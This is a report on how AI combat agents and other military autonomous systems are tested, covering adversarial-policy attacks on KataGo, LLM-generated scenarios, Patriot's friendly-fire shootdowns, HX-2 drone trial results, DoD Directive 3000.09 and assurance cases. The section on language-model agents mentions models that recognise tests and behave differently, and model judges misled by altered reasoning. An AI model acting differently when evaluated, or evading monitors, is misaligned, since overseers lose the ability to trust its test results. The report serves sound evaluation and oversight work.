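KataGo had beaten every ordinary opponent, but that record was almost useless for predicting how it would do against one trained specifically to beat it. The KataGo experiments make it plausible that a combat agent's perfect record could be just as uninformative, though Go differs from air combat in ways that may weaken the comparison.

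A Go player can put a stone on almost any free point, while a pilot setting a trap has to stay alive and can only fly where the aircraft is able to go. The attacker also played against an exact copy of KataGo, whereas an enemy could get an exact copy of a combat agent only by capturing or stealing the software. This may protect the agent less than it seems to, because an enemy might practise on a similar agent, and the human expert's trick worked on programs other than the one the attacker had trained against.

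Other experiments come closer to flight. Tseng and colleagues recount that, before the KataGo work, Gleave and others had trained such attackers against simulated humanoid robots, which must control their bodies continuously, as an agent must control an aircraft. Those robots performed below human level, so the result did not show whether more capable agents would resist. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, in simulations with many agents, retraining the victims against three fixed attackers gave protection that collapsed once the attackers had also retrained and their number had changed.

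The inference from KataGo to any particular combat agent remains an analogy unless someone has run the experiment on that agent in a combat simulation. The tester would freeze the agent, train an opponent against it alone, and then have that opponent fight the ordinary opponents the agent has already beaten. If the new opponent beats the agent but loses to the ordinary opponents, the agent has a specific weakness that its record did not show. If it beats them too, it may simply be a better pilot.

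One such opponent would not be enough. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes a test of six defences against 432 attackers that differed only in their training settings. The most effective 5% of attackers against one defence had little overlap with the most effective 5% against another. An attacker that beat the previous version of an agent may therefore be the wrong one for testing the next version, and surviving a single attacker is weak evidence that an agent is robust.

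### Scenarios written by language models

The searches described so far vary settings that a programmer has made adjustable. A language model can instead generate written scenarios from a description of the system and its surroundings, and software then converts them into a form the simulator can run.

Hodge and colleagues built such a system on a laptop in 2026. One language model writes scenarios and revises them using criticism from another. A simulated robot then attempts each scenario 50 times. The robot must visit numbered tiles around a circular room in the right order without hitting obstacles. If it completes 45 or fewer attempts, or collides more than 24 times, the system prompts the first model for similar scenarios. If it does well, the system prompts for something different from the recent ones.

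The team compared 512 generated scenarios with two sets of 512 random layouts. The robot's typical score was higher in the generated scenarios, but it also failed more often and more of its runs went very badly. In the worst scenario, with a dense cluster of obstacles near the start, it collided 89 times in 50 attempts. The written descriptions help engineers see what such cases have in common, which is harder with a list of coordinates.

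Random placement is a weak baseline, though, because the robot had trained on millions of random layouts. The team did not compare the language models with a search method such as adaptive stress testing. When the team removed the system description from the instructions, the models put obstacles on the robot's starting point, which makes a scenario impossible without revealing anything about the robot.

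*AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026) proposes a similar loop for drones, but it is an early design without test results. In its example, a drone searching a forested canyon loses sight of a missing person when gusts and poor satellite navigation coincide near dense trees. A language model reads the flight record, suggests a cause and writes follow-up scenarios, perhaps with stronger gusts or an earlier navigation failure. Agrawal and colleagues warn that the model may invent a convincing explanation, so they want each explanation to cite specific moments in the record and be reviewed by a developer.

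The main appeal of using a language model to test combat agents is that it might suggest a kind of situation no programmer had included, such as an airliner crossing the fight or a data link carrying false positions. The simulator still has to be able to represent that situation. The white paper *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that testing methods from civilian industry have yet to be proven against an adversary who interferes.

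### Checking what a search finds

Some of the failures that a search finds in a simulator could not happen in reality. In some of the ACAS X near collisions, pilots flew the opposite way to their instructions before obeying them. In others, an aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards another. This is even rarer in practice than in the simulation, because real pilots would have had an earlier warning that the simulator left out. One pair of aircraft started from positions they might not have been able to reach.

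Errors in a combat simulator could mislead a search even more, because a program rewarded for causing failures will exploit any error that helps it. In the four-level air combat scheme, lining up for an instant is usually enough for a kill, so a search would probably produce opponents that win that way. Engineers who trained the agent to avoid this would be fixing a failure that exists only in the simulator.

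Testers can replay failures in a second simulator, built by another team, to filter out those that depend on errors in one simulator. Reproducing a failure in real flight is harder, because the most interesting failures are often the most dangerous. The ACAS X developers flew 279 scripted encounters, all with safe distances between the aircraft, and used the data to correct their simulators. Testers of combat agents could likewise check the conditions that led to a failure separately. If an agent crashes in simulation after a two-second gap in its radar data, they can check in ordinary flight whether the radar ever produces such gaps.

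A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret. When the search found no near collision, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the program had missed it. Katz and colleagues note that stress testing gives no guarantees, and nine months of flights in normal operations still revealed changes that ACAS X needed. Mathematical proof can give guarantees, but only for narrow properties and under stated assumptions. Engineers can check, for example, that a neural network version of ACAS X always advises a climb when both aircraft are level and the other one is below, but nobody can define winning a fight that precisely.

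Testers could plant faults to measure how far to trust a search that finds nothing. They would make 20 copies of the agent, train a different weakness into each, and run the same search on all of them. If the search found 19 of the weaknesses, finding nothing in the original agent would be fair evidence that the agent has no similar weakness, but it would be very weak evidence if the search had found only five.

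## What fielded systems have shown about earlier testing

The fighter agents on the X-62A and AIR's F-16s have fought only in tests, so evidence of how test results carry over to war has to come from other systems. The best-documented is Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system. Its computer classifies each object in the sky and, in one mode, fires without waiting for a person, though it follows rules engineers wrote by hand and is not a trained combat agent. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot stopped the enemy missiles it engaged but also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

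### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot fires only after an operator authorises it in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and mistakes are easier to make.

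Hawley, a psychologist at the Army's research laboratory, worked on early studies that found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft. The Army at first told crews not to use it. But crews needed it in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to control each step of an engagement. The war left the Army confident in the automatic mode, and the Army then reduced operators' training and experience. Hawley warned of the danger in a 1992 paper but couldn't persuade the Army to change course. Hawley therefore has an interest in being proved right, but official inquiries also criticised how crews had learned to trust the system.

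### The Tornado and the F/A-18

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just the threat from Iraq, and were so broad that a descending jet could meet them.

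Patriot also queried the Tornado through IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio system that sends a coded signal and identifies an aircraft as friendly if it returns the correct code. No reply could mean an enemy or a friend with a fault. The Tornado didn't reply, probably because its IFF had lost power without warning the crew. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the operators had limited information about other air traffic. They had about a minute to decide and had been trained to fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

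Hawley reports that commanders then kept Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone would check again before firing. On 2 April, radar interference made the system show a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the ballistic missile and instead found a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot was killed.

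The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises a different account from US Central Command. In that account, operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and the centre ordered the launch. Each battery's report made the others more confident, but if one source of interference had misled both batteries, their agreement was only weak evidence of a missile.

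If Hawley is right, testers needed to try out the standby procedure, which commanders had adopted in the ten days between the two shootdowns. If Central Command is right, crews instead needed exercises in which several batteries make the same mistake at once.

### What earlier exercises had found

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that encrypted IFF had "performed very poorly" in Iraq. It said many training exercises had shown the same problem, and it was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a fix.

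Other records support the Board. *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* (Boese) quotes a military spokesperson confirming that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a March 2000 exercise and had "unintended engagements" with friendly forces in an April 2002 exercise. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* cites a 1996 Pentagon report of "very high" friendly-fire levels in tests, and an exercise in which Patriot would have shot down four F-16s if its missiles had been real. CBS-11 News (2004) reported that, in the months before the invasion, friendly aircraft had appeared as enemy missiles to a Patriot unit in Jordan.

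Existing exercises had already shown that Patriot might fire at friendly aircraft, so the Army did not need a harder scenario to find the fault. It went to war without fixing it. Philip Coyle, who oversaw the Pentagon's operational testing until 2001, told CBS News that hitting the target had taken priority over avoiding friendly fire. A system with this fault would pass a gate that counted only hits.

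A harder test might still have exposed the particular causes. It is unclear from public accounts whether the exercises involved overly broad classification criteria or false tracks from interference. Testers could have flown a jet with its IFF switched off, in a normal landing descent, towards a battery that had lost contact with its headquarters. That would have combined most of the conditions that led to the Tornado's loss.

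After 2003 the Army added incidents like those in Iraq to its training and had more people check each decision to fire. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events did not follow the test script. Practising responses to the old accidents had not fully prepared crews for new situations.

The cruiser USS Gettysburg, a crewed US warship, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in a similar accident in December 2024. Janes reports that the Navy's investigation partly blamed a lack of joint training between the ship and the rest of its carrier group. In that case, one stage of preparation had been inadequate, whereas Patriot's exercises had already revealed the problem.

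### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Other sensors confirmed eight of the interceptions, and the Board considered the ninth a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

This record was better than testing had suggested. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, only two of seven PAC-3 missiles, the newest type, had destroyed their targets in operational tests before the war. But crews in Iraq mostly fired the older PAC-2, and the Iraqi missiles were slower than the Scuds of 1991 and did not break up in flight.

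Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights during the 30 days of the campaign, more than 4,000 for every missile Patriot engaged. Patriot shot down two of these aircraft, about one per 20,000 flights, but they made up 18% of the 11 targets it hit. A test with ten enemy missiles and 20 friendly aircraft would give a good idea of how well the system hits missiles, but would probably not reveal a friendly-fire problem that rare.

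The Board also pointed out that about 60 Patriot units were watching the sky. If each had observed every flight, there would have been 2.46 million encounters between a unit and a friendly aircraft. Even a tiny chance of error adds up over that many:

| Chance of shooting down the aircraft in one encounter | Expected shootdowns | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 2.5 | 91% |
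| 1 in 10 million | 0.25 | 22% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.025 | 2% |

Under the rule for clean records, testers would need about three million error-free encounters to rule out even the first of these rates, far more than any live exercise provides.

The true number of encounters was smaller, since no unit could see every flight, and the risk varied between them. An aircraft descending towards a battery with a silent IFF was in far more danger than one crossing high overhead with its IFF working. Errors had also occurred in the exercises, which must have involved far fewer encounters. The number of encounters therefore helps explain why shootdowns happened in the war, but the error was common enough in some conditions to show up in exercises.

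The Board recommended giving operators more control, but Patriot needs its automation when many missiles arrive together. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission. No more ballistic missiles came, but Hawley says the order effectively took the units out of the fight, because such missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission.

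### Helsing's HX-2 in Ukraine

The HX-2 is an AI-guided attack drone made by Helsing, the company whose agent flew the Gripen E. It can wait over an area until an operator approves a target, then dive into the target. Helsing said the drone had hit its targets "close to or at 100 percent" of the time in trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya. United24 Media reported 17 hits in 17 launches in Germany, but The Jerusalem Post, citing the Financial Times, placed the 17 hits in Kenya and reported five in Germany.

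Politico's *Germany is betting big on killer drones* (2026) reports, citing German defence ministry information, that the HX-2 drone reached its target in five of 14 missions in Ukraine. Helsing replied that Ukrainian forces had used too few of the drones to draw reliable conclusions, and that lower hit rates in combat are not unusual.

Helsing is right that 14 missions are too few to give a precise hit rate, since the results are consistent with anything from about 13% to 65%. But they are enough to show that the drones hit less often than in the trials. The 17 hits in a row in the trials suggest a hit rate of at least 84%, and a drone with that rate would have less than one chance in 10,000 of hitting five times or fewer in 14 missions. If both records are accurate, the conditions, the crews or the drones must have differed.

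The drones may well have been different. The Kyiv Post, citing a Bloomberg report on an internal German presentation, says the HX-2s intended for Ukraine lacked the components for their AI guidance. If so, their results are little evidence of how well the AI works. According to the presentation, only 25% of the drones launched in frontline tests. Helsing denied that the HX-2 had a high failure rate at take-off, and the German ministry said its leadership had not approved the presentation.

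A trial that counts only drones that take off could show a perfect hit rate even when few launch. If a quarter launch and all of those hit, a commander who orders 100 strikes gets 25 hits.

The reports also disagree about why missions failed. Politico's documents mostly attribute the failures to technical faults, such as unstable video and trouble acquiring targets, rather than to Russian countermeasures. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's military rejects German Helsing drones over critical flaw*, also drawing on Bloomberg, cites three sources who said that jamming had repeatedly disrupted communication with the drones. A more realistic trial, in which ordinary soldiers launched drones from field positions, over long distances and against jamming, could have tested for any of these problems. There is no public evidence that testers saw the faults in the earlier trials and ignored them.

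The drone's later record looks better. *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites an industry source who said in October 2026 that Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of missions with the drone over the past year, though the source gave no hit rate. Helsing also claimed a "100% strike rate" in three weeks of trials in Portugal, which included moving targets and jammed satellite navigation. This was a harder test, but jamming satellite navigation does not test how the drone performs when its link to the operator is jammed.

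In November 2026 the HX-2 passed live-fire tests in Germany. Höller (2026) reports in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* that the procurement office did not disclose the number of shots or the success rate. The tests covered the approach to the target and the warhead's effect, so they would not have shown whether the drone launches reliably.

### Drone boats off California

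In April 2025, a US Navy unit announced a successful demonstration of software that controlled drone boats made by BlackSea. That August, Jeans reported for Reuters on two accidents that followed. In one test, a BlackSea boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Weeks later, in July, a drone boat stalled during a test off California. While officials worked on a software fault, another drone boat ran into the stalled boat and vaulted over its deck. BlackSea had built one of the two drone boats, and its rival Saronic had built the other.

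A person with direct knowledge told Jeans that software failures and human error had caused both accidents. The problems included poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. A successful demonstration of one supplier's software might not reveal such a fault.

The Navy, BlackSea and Saronic declined to comment. Two people told Jeans that the Pentagon had paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. L3Harris said it "stands behind the safety, integrity and capability" of its product.

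The July test was itself a harder scenario, and it exposed the fault before anyone relied on the boats in war. But BlackSea was already producing dozens of boats a month, so the Navy may have to correct the fault in many boats it has already bought. Jeans doesn't report whether the Navy had found and fixed the cause of the towing accident before it ran the July test.

### Missing successes and disputed causes

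Reporters cover accidents and leaked documents but rarely write about a drone that works as it did in trials, so these cases can't show how often systems that pass their tests later fail. Estimating that rate would require a list of systems that passed comparable trials and a record of what happened to each in operations.

Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reports that two of the company's Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests in November 2025. Anduril called the failures that Reuters documented "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests, and said the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. It did not provide the results of those flights, and Reuters could not find out how many had failed, so the drone's failure rate cannot be calculated from the report.

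Early reports of success can also be wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army said Patriot had intercepted 45 of the 47 Scuds it had targeted. It later reduced the number to 24, and a congressional investigation found good evidence for no more than four.

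## From test results to a decision to field

Testers report what an agent did, but the decision to field it usually belongs to officials who also weigh military need, cost and schedule. For US weapons that can choose their own targets, the main rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

### Who has to approve an autonomous weapon

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development starts, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. The third is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

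Many combat agents wouldn't need this review. In DARPA's plan for ACE, a human would choose the targets and the agent would fly the aircraft. A weapon that engages only targets an operator has selected counts as semi-autonomous, so it doesn't need the senior officials' approval. Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, as long as they target equipment rather than people. Patriot's automatic mode would probably qualify for this exemption.

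A weapon can also change category without any change to its software. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission but wait for an operator's decision before they strike. If a commander wanted to drop that step, the senior officials would have to approve it first, and testers would need new evidence about whether the drone picks the right targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisions systems in which AI starts actions and humans monitor them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always involved in critical decisions.

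The directive's testing duties also apply to semi-autonomous weapons. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt and use countermeasures. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour, and they must test later changes to confirm that critical safety features still work. Before the weapon is fielded, they must also show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Retesting makes quick correction harder, because every change to a trained agent creates a new version to test.

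The directive makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Its stated goal is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. It doesn't set a failure rate, pass mark or number of trials, which is reasonable because no single number would suit both a small interceptor drone and a fighter. But outsiders can't tell what standard officials apply in practice. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson says the department can't comment on the review of any particular weapon.

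The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver covers the two approvals but not the testing duties, so a weapon that skips the review should still go through realistic tests. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of waivers, according to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

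### Changes in 2026 and a gap in the testing manual

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The deadline passed in September, but no revised text appears to be public as of early December. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, some of which may stay classified.

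The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put the review process into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that would also set testing criteria and create a record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such a record would help researchers estimate how often fielded systems fail. The bill would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work against adaptive enemies, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

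The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out more detailed procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers must have a test set that shares no examples with the training data and that developers never see. It must include unfamiliar examples and allow for erroneous inputs. For a combat agent, this would mean a final test on unseen scenarios.

The manual explicitly does not apply to reinforcement learning, so an agent trained that way must meet the directive's general requirements without the manual's specific procedures. The Pentagon plans to update the manual when test procedures for such methods mature. For developmental tests, engineers can also use the Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems (2025).

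International rules are at an earlier stage. The Science Diplomat reported that governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed in November 2026 to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. They have not yet agreed on a text, so it is too early to know whether the rules will require particular tests. The drafters will also have to agree on what an autonomous weapon is, a question that has held up the talks for years, according to Just Security.

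### What an assurance case contains

The US directive lists what officials must verify before fielding but doesn't explain how they should reason from a test result to a verdict. British practice documents more of that reasoning. The UK's Defence Standard 00-56 calls for a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. An assurance case extends this idea from safety to any claim about the fielded system, such as how often it wins.

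Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, divide an assurance case into three parts. The claim states what must be true for the system to be acceptable. The evidence is what testers observed. The argument explains why the test results apply to the system in use. They worry most about a case with a clear claim and plenty of evidence but a poor argument, because it can look complete.

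### One case worked through

Suppose an air force wants to use version 7 of an invented agent for a limited job. It claims that version 7, flying an F-16 with a pilot on board, will win at least 60% of one-on-one fights that begin 20 to 40 nautical miles apart. The claim covers only opponents that a person has identified as hostile, and only fights without jamming. The testers have four results:

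| Test of version 7 | Result | What it shows by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated fights, drawn at random from the claim's conditions | 2,550 wins in 3,000 | The agent wins about 85% of fights in the simulator |
| Live flights that track a crewed jet by radar | Errors within the simulated range on 58 of 60 flights | The simulator models the radar fairly well |
| Live fights against crewed F-16s, with simulated missiles | 45 wins in 60 | The agent wins more than about 64% of fights against these pilots |
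| Simulated fights against an opponent trained only to beat version 7 | The opponent won 70% by approaching at very low altitude | The agent has a weakness |

The live fights matter most. The agent won 45 of 60, or 75%, which is ten percentage points lower than in simulation, so the simulated fights were probably too easy. We can be 95% confident that the agent's true win rate in live fights is at least about 64%, which is enough for the claim.

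To apply that figure to war, though, the air force also has to argue that the squadron will receive exactly version 7, on the same type of processor; that the starting positions in the live fights are typical of those in the claim; that the test pilots fought about as well as the enemy would, in comparable aircraft; and that the simulated missiles hit and missed as real ones would.

The 60 fights can't establish any of these four points. For that, the air force would need software records, a random draw of starting positions, intelligence about enemy tactics, and missile firings at uncrewed targets. If a reviewer is 90% sure of each point and the points are independent, there is only a 66% chance that all four are true. If one is false, the agent might still win 60% of its fights, but the tests would no longer be good evidence that it will.

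The agent's weakness against attackers flying low is a more immediate problem. The air force can't solve it by limiting the claim to opponents who fly high, because the enemy chooses its own altitude. A condition like that protects the user only if the user controls it or can notice a change soon enough to act. The condition about jamming has the same flaw unless the pilot can recognise jamming and take over before the agent makes a serious mistake.

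The developer could instead retrain the agent to handle low attackers, but that would produce version 8, and the results for version 7 might not apply to it.

The argument can also fail after approval. If the air force moves version 7 to an uncrewed jet, the claim no longer covers it. If the enemy gets a missile with twice the range, the agent may turn away too late. The record of 45 wins would still be accurate, but the agent would now face different fights. Under the US directive, a weapon that has passed the senior review needs another review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change enough to fall outside the original approval.

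### Why language-model agents with memory are harder to test

Richard and colleagues studied how agents built on large AI models, such as language models, might help commanders direct forces. These agents plan, use other software and remember earlier work, and are a different kind of software from a dogfighting agent. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a system of this kind, Agent Network, which is meant to scan intelligence and present options to commanders. A language model that assigned targets to a group of drones would raise the same problems.

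The team screened 26 documents, mainly from US, British and NATO organisations, and extracted 240 testing practices. It found that these practices rely on eight assumptions, and that agents of this kind weaken all of them:

| What testers assume | How the agent can weaken the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can sort its behaviour into classes and test examples of each | It puts together new actions as it works |
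| They know what inputs it will receive | It chooses which sources to consult |
| It connects to a fixed set of systems | It gains new tools and connections after approval |
| Repeated trials reveal a stable pattern | Small differences build up over many steps |
| Results stay valid until someone changes the system | Its memory changes during use |
| Its objective stays the same | It reorders its priorities as events unfold |
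| Tests of the parts help predict the whole | Agents send each other messages that nobody specified in advance |
| A person can supervise it | It may work too fast for a person to follow |

A fixed flight policy, meaning a trained network that changes only when engineers retrain it, fits more of these assumptions. It receives the same types of sensor data and sends commands to the same controls in every fight. Some flight agents remember recent sensor readings, but testers can clear that memory before each fight.

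Clearing a planning assistant's memory would defeat its purpose. In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, a system tracks the situation at sea across officers' shift changes. It passes on its inferences along with real observations, and the incoming officer can't tell them apart. Because the software hasn't changed, nothing prompts a new test, even though the system may no longer behave as it did when it passed.

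Another of their scenarios shows why sorting behaviour into classes can fail. A system proposes two reassignments. One would move a maintenance unit between support areas. The other would move a unit that is protecting the main attacking force, leaving that force without cover an hour before the attack. A tester who sorted proposals by type would put both in the same class and might examine only the harmless one.

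Some language models can recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently, so a good test result may not predict how they will behave once fielded.

Richard and colleagues conclude that publicly documented methods can't support broad claims about how a whole system of this kind will behave. They think testers could support narrower claims as the methods mature. For example, testers might show that the agent is fit for a single role in stated conditions, that its intermediate steps are sound, that other software blocks forbidden actions, or that results vary by only a known amount between runs.

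Blocking forbidden actions is the most familiar of these ideas, since the X-62A's safety trips already do it for flight limits. It is harder when the rule concerns a commander's intentions, which nobody can define as exactly as a minimum altitude. Developers of self-driving cars can state the conditions by listing road types, weather and speeds. This is harder for combat agents because an enemy will try to create conditions that aren't on the list.

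Checking every intermediate step takes a lot of work, so testers may want a second language model to judge the steps instead. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised a model judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. They recommend using these judges to explore an agent's behaviour rather than to certify it.

The team inferred the problems from how agents work and what test methods require, without running experiments, and it notes that classified programmes may have better methods. It excluded classical machine learning, so its conclusion doesn't automatically apply to a flight agent. Still, version 7's developers would face a milder form of the same difficulty. Even with a fixed network, they could support a claim about only one kind of fight.

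### Fielding in stages, and evidence that expires

Some questions can't be settled before a system enters service. For these, Richard and colleagues propose treating approval as a continuing decision. The military would field the system in stages, monitor its behaviour, and set conditions under which the test evidence expires. A named person or office would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

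The air force might first approve version 7 for patrols over its own territory, where it knows the other air traffic and a mistake is easier to contain. It could allow missions near the enemy only after reviewing the records of those patrols. The approval might lapse after a year, after any retraining, or when the enemy introduces a new missile. Reviewing the system each year would catch gradual changes that nobody had reported.

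Monitoring finds common faults much sooner than rare ones. If the agent makes a dangerous mistake on one flight in 100 and the squadron flies it 50 times a month, the chance of seeing the mistake is about 40% in the first month and 95% within six months. At the same flying rate, a mistake that occurs on one flight in 10,000 would more likely than not stay hidden for ten years. If that mistake is shooting down a friendly aircraft, the squadron may discover the fault only when someone is killed.

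Someone also has to do the monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The office questioned ten officials about ten military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage, so we can't tell from the survey how common the problem is.

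The Pentagon is already making some approvals provisional. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to field counter-drone weapons faster. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, officials are to grant interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. They must also weigh the danger of delay, which is reasonable because troops may die while they wait for defences. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth reissued the memo in November, so some details may have changed.

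The September memo also barred the armed services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change created new risk. This rule avoids wasted work on equipment that stays the same, but it would suit an agent with memory less well, because the agent can change without anyone declaring it.

Another Pentagon initiative, Project Agincourt, gives combat a formal role in judging autonomous weapons. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes the project's leaders as writing that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems the military expands and which it cuts. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists one task force as responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. Combining these roles could help testers learn quickly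 from the troops, but it could also pressure testers to pass weapons their own organisation is trying to deploy.

With all of these measures, part of the testing happens during operations. Allied crews and civilians near a battle have not agreed to the risk of an unproven agent, as a test pilot has. The evidence may also be poor, because the records can be lost when an aircraft fails in combat. Once troops depend on a weapon, commanders may be reluctant to withdraw it when its approval expires.

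Supporters of staged fielding can argue that no test includes a real enemy, so the first use of any weapon in war is partly a test. Starting with the missions where mistakes would do the least harm is better than fielding the weapon everywhere at once. But this argument justifies leaving a question unanswered until combat only if testers could not have answered it earlier. It would not have justified sending Patriot to Iraq with a friendly-fire problem that exercises had already revealed.
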